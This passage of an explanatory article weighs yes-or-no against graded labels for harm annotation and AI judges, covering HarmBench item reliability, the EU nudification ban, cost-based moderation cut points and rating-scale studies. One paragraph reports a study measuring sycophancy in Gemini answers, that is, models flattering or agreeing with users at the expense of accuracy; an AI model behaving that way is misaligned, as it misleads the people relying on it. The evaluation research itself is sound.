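Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They split their language models into two halves, picked the 25 HarmBench items that looked sharpest in one half, and checked them in the other. The items kept only 38% of their estimated sharpness. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised the figure to 76%, so about a quarter of the apparent sharpness still came from which models happened to be in the sample.

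Claims about individual prompts are therefore the least reliable, including claims that a prompt is unusually hard or favors one developer. The evidence for more than one dimension is stronger. In a separate check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted the results of language models left out of the fitting, and two dimensions did far better than one. The HarmBench audit held out responses but not whole models, so its result is weaker evidence about new models. The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones should appear under any estimation method, because it would be visible in simple pass rates.

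Researchers can check the rest for their own data by simulating results from their fitted model and seeing whether the software recovers the values used in the simulation. Jiang and colleagues recommend this check, according to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026).

Researchers with small samples don't have to discard grades, either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that accepts fractional scores as well as passes and failures, using the same two parameters per item. An answer that earned three quarters of the marks could count as 0.75. This avoids the extra thresholds that worried the HarmBench auditors, but it assumes that the step from 0.5 to 0.75 is as large as the step from 0.75 to 1.

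## When is a two-way label right even for a graded quality?

A two-way label suits a decision with two options, such as whether a forum deletes a message or leaves it up. A moderator who has to defend a deletion to the user needs a verdict and a reason, and "this broke the rule against threats" is easier to check than a severity score of 6.3. Yes-or-no questions are probably also quicker to answer, which matters for annotators who read disturbing material all day. Finer grades may also give false precision. The hate speech raters, for example, couldn't use the middle grades for genocide as intended.

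These arguments justify a yes-or-no answer at some point between reading a text and acting on it, but only the ones about speed and false precision are reasons for the annotator to give that answer.

### Categories made by rule

A law can create a category where none existed. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" systems, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The provision, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. A system either falls under the ban or doesn't, just as a driver is either over the speed limit or not, even though speed is continuous.

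A two-way label is the right record of such a verdict. But the verdict rests partly on matters of degree, because an image can be more or less realistic and a blurred face more or less identifiable. Explicit consent is closer to a yes-or-no fact. Providers also need "adequate technical safeguards" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and adequacy is a matter of degree too. The fine can also vary, up to a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

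Suppose a company tests its image generator and labels each output "prohibited" or "permitted". If a court later decides that cartoonish images count as realistic, the company will have to review all the permitted outputs again. If it had recorded realism, identifiability and consent separately, it could look up the outputs it had permitted only because they weren't realistic enough.

### A cut point from costs

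When an action is yes or no, the costs of the two possible mistakes determine the best cut point. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed harm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average costs are:

- flagging the message: (1 − p) × C_FP
- leaving it up: p × C_FN

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the forum should flag a message when

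p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut point is a 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 chance of harm. Let a false alarm be a loss of 1. For a message with a 20% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 1.8 if it is left up and 0.8 if it is flagged. At a 5% chance, those losses are 0.45 and 0.95.

With this cut point, the forum will flag many messages that are probably harmless. Annotators who are asked "Is this harmful?" presumably say yes when they think harm is more likely than not, which is a cut point of 0.5. That is correct only if flagging a harmless message is as bad as missing a harmful one. A yes-or-no question therefore leaves annotators to weigh these mistakes, usually without knowing how bad each one is.

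The rule requires accurate probabilities, so about 10% of the messages scored 0.1 must turn out to be harmful. It also assumes that a message is either harmful or not, and that all harmful messages do the same damage. If harm varies by degree, the forum should instead compare the expected damage from keeping a message with the damage from deleting it. Suppose deleting any message does 1 unit of damage. A message that is 90% likely to be a mild insult, which would do 0.5 units, has an expected damage of 0.45 and should stay up. A message with a 3% chance of being a death threat, which would do 100 units, has an expected damage of 3 and should be deleted.

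### Changing the cut point later

Policies change, and so does the seriousness of each kind of error. The table shows what the forum should do with four messages if a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, nine times as bad, or equally bad.

| Probability of harm | 19 times (cut at 0.05) | Nine times (cut at 0.1) | Same cost (cut at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
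| 0.07 | Flag | Leave up | Leave up |
| 0.30 | Flag | Flag | Leave up |
| 0.80 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

If the forum stored the probabilities, it can switch columns immediately. If it stored only the labels from the 0.1 cut, the first two messages are both "safe" and the last two are both "harmful". The forum can't tell which safe message to flag under the stricter policy or which harmful one to restore under the looser one, so somebody has to assess the messages again.

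In *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), a language model judged 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also gave a verdict on whether the answer had challenged the user or agreed. The verdict caught 96% of the severe cases (scores of 4 or more) but only 6% of the moderate cases, which were seven times as common as the severe ones.

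Keough calls this a blind spot of binary evaluation, but it looks more like a cut point near 4, which might be fine for someone who cares only about severe cases. Someone who also cares about moderate cases can find them by lowering the cut on the scores to 3, which the verdicts alone don't allow. The verdict and the score also partly measure different things, since an answer can both correct a user and flatter them.

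A stored score is less useful when the rule changes to cover something the score doesn't measure. If the forum bans posting home addresses, its old threat scores won't identify the messages that contain one.

### Are yes-or-no answers quicker and more reliable?

Yes-or-no labels seem to save only a modest amount of time. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), five people averaged 45.2 seconds per yes-or-no preference label, and five others averaged 52.8 seconds per label on a five-point scale. The yes-or-no group could therefore produce 17% more labels in the same time. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a median split needs about 40% more labels than five equal groups do, so the extra speed doesn't make up for the lost information. When annotators relabeled some examples a week later, the yes-or-no labels were also slightly less consistent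 (0.73, compared with 0.76 for the scale). With five people per group, these differences may come from the people rather than the formats.

Raters probably spend most of their time reading or looking rather than choosing a grade. The DIVE raters took about 37 minutes to judge roughly 50 images, or 44 seconds each, even though they answered two five-point harm questions and a question about the type of harm for every image. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50, which is 45 cents per image. At that rate, ratings from 30 people would cost $13.50 per image, so the number of raters is likely to affect the budget far more than the number of grades.

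Rating a text in parts takes longer than rating it as a whole. Experts in *CQA-Eval* (2025) took 239 seconds to rate a medical answer as a whole and 460 seconds to rate it in detail. Rating only three sentences in detail took about as long as rating the answer as a whole, and it didn't lower agreement.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that yes-or-no labels are more reliable. Human experts and AI judges judged whether research reports met each criterion on a list fully, partly or not at all. Agreement between humans and AI, measured by an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, was 0.53 to 0.57. When the researchers counted "partly" as "not at all", it rose to 0.72 to 0.76. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without better distinguishing between reports.

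That conclusion seems too strong. If all verdicts are equally common, random guessing scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, and that gap is nearly as large as the one the researchers found. They also collected verdicts on three levels and merged them into two afterwards, so nobody answered a yes-or-no question. This gave them the higher agreement without losing the finer verdicts.

Yes-or-no judging works very well when the quality is close to a true category. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave AI judges difficult exam questions, a model's answers and the correct answers. The judges marked the answers right or wrong with 96.5% accuracy on average, although most of the reference verdicts came from the judges' own consensus. Judges with similar accuracy still made very different kinds of mistakes. On 124 items where nearly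 all the judges agreed, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers, and others only by rejecting right ones. An audit of yes-or-no labels should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### Do fine scales add false precision?

For AI judges, small differences in score often mean little. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models score the same texts on 16 different scales. They converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided it into thirds. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it allowed decimals, moved about 20% of texts into a different third. For toxicity, the figure was 29% to 40%, depending on the feature. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria barely helped.

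But coarser scales weren't more stable. Switching between whole numbers and decimals moved 18% to 20% of texts into a different third whether the scale had three points or 21. If false precision were the main problem, fewer texts should have moved on the three-point scale.

The choice of numbers on a scale may matter more than how many there are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that AI judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Jo and colleagues saw a similar shift and recommend that toxicity scales start at no toxicity and avoid negative numbers. Even describing each grade doesn't fully determine its meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to the described grades, and this affected every AI judge tested to some degree.

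Two studies favor scales of about five points. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 people and six language models rate 150 items. People and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the study doesn't really compare few grades with many. *PersistBench* (2026) compared scales of five to ten points, and its three AI judges agreed most on the five-point scale, but it used only 30 samples. Neither study included a yes-or-no question, which might well have produced the highest raw agreement because two options leave fewer ways to disagree, but that wouldn't make it the most informative format.

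### Choosing a format

| Design | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no from several annotators | The share of people who think the text crosses the line | A full reading for each vote; no information about severity once everyone says yes |
| Three levels | Which texts fall between two cut points | A second boundary to define; the middle level can mean either "moderate" or "unsure" |
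| Ordinal scale with described grades | The order of severity, and roughly how far apart texts are | Writing and testing the descriptions; slightly slower answers |
| Component questions | Which conditions a text meets | More questions per text |
| Pairwise ranking by severity | Small differences in severity | Many comparisons; no cut point |

Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that scores can move closer to a cut point or further from it without changing any pass-or-fail verdict. With a cut at 0.5, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both pass, and so do 0.55 and 0.7. A second cut at 0.8 would distinguish the two pairs, because only the first has a score above it. Cole therefore recommends at least three grades when developers use AI judges' verdicts to train models, though the underlying statistical model failed on one of the three datasets. Graded labels can also be slow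 to produce. Tasawong and colleagues' method averages ten model judgments per text and is over 100 times slower than a guard model that judges once, so it suits labeling training data but not live moderation.

When a rule defines a category, the natural choice is to ask one component question for each condition. *JudgmentBench* (2026), however, describes the risk that a rater's overall impression of a text influences every answer. The wording also needs care, since Sharma and colleagues found that short examples in the criteria raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20.

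Pairwise comparisons produce somewhat more consistent orderings than ratings do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators' rankings of aesthetic quality correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. But comparisons aren't necessarily faster, and eight people in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) saved no significant time with them. Fully ranking 1,000 texts takes around 8,500 comparisons even if nobody makes a mistake, and the ranking still doesn't show where "unsafe" begins.

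For a true category, such as whether a post contains a working password, several yes-or-no votes are enough, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. For a continuum, the best default seems to be a scale of about five described grades, where 0 means none of the quality. The forum could also compare the worst messages in pairs, since their order matters most and the top grade may be too broad.

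If nobody knows whether the quality is a category or a continuum, it's safest to collect graded answers to several component questions from different annotators. The forum can later use those ratings to test for a category, and can still convert them into yes-or-no labels. It could also ask each annotator whether the message breaks the current rule, which should take only a few more seconds because the annotator has already read the message. If most annotators say yes from grade 2 for insults but only from grade 3 for threats, they are applying the rule more leniently to threats, and the forum can decide whether it wants that.
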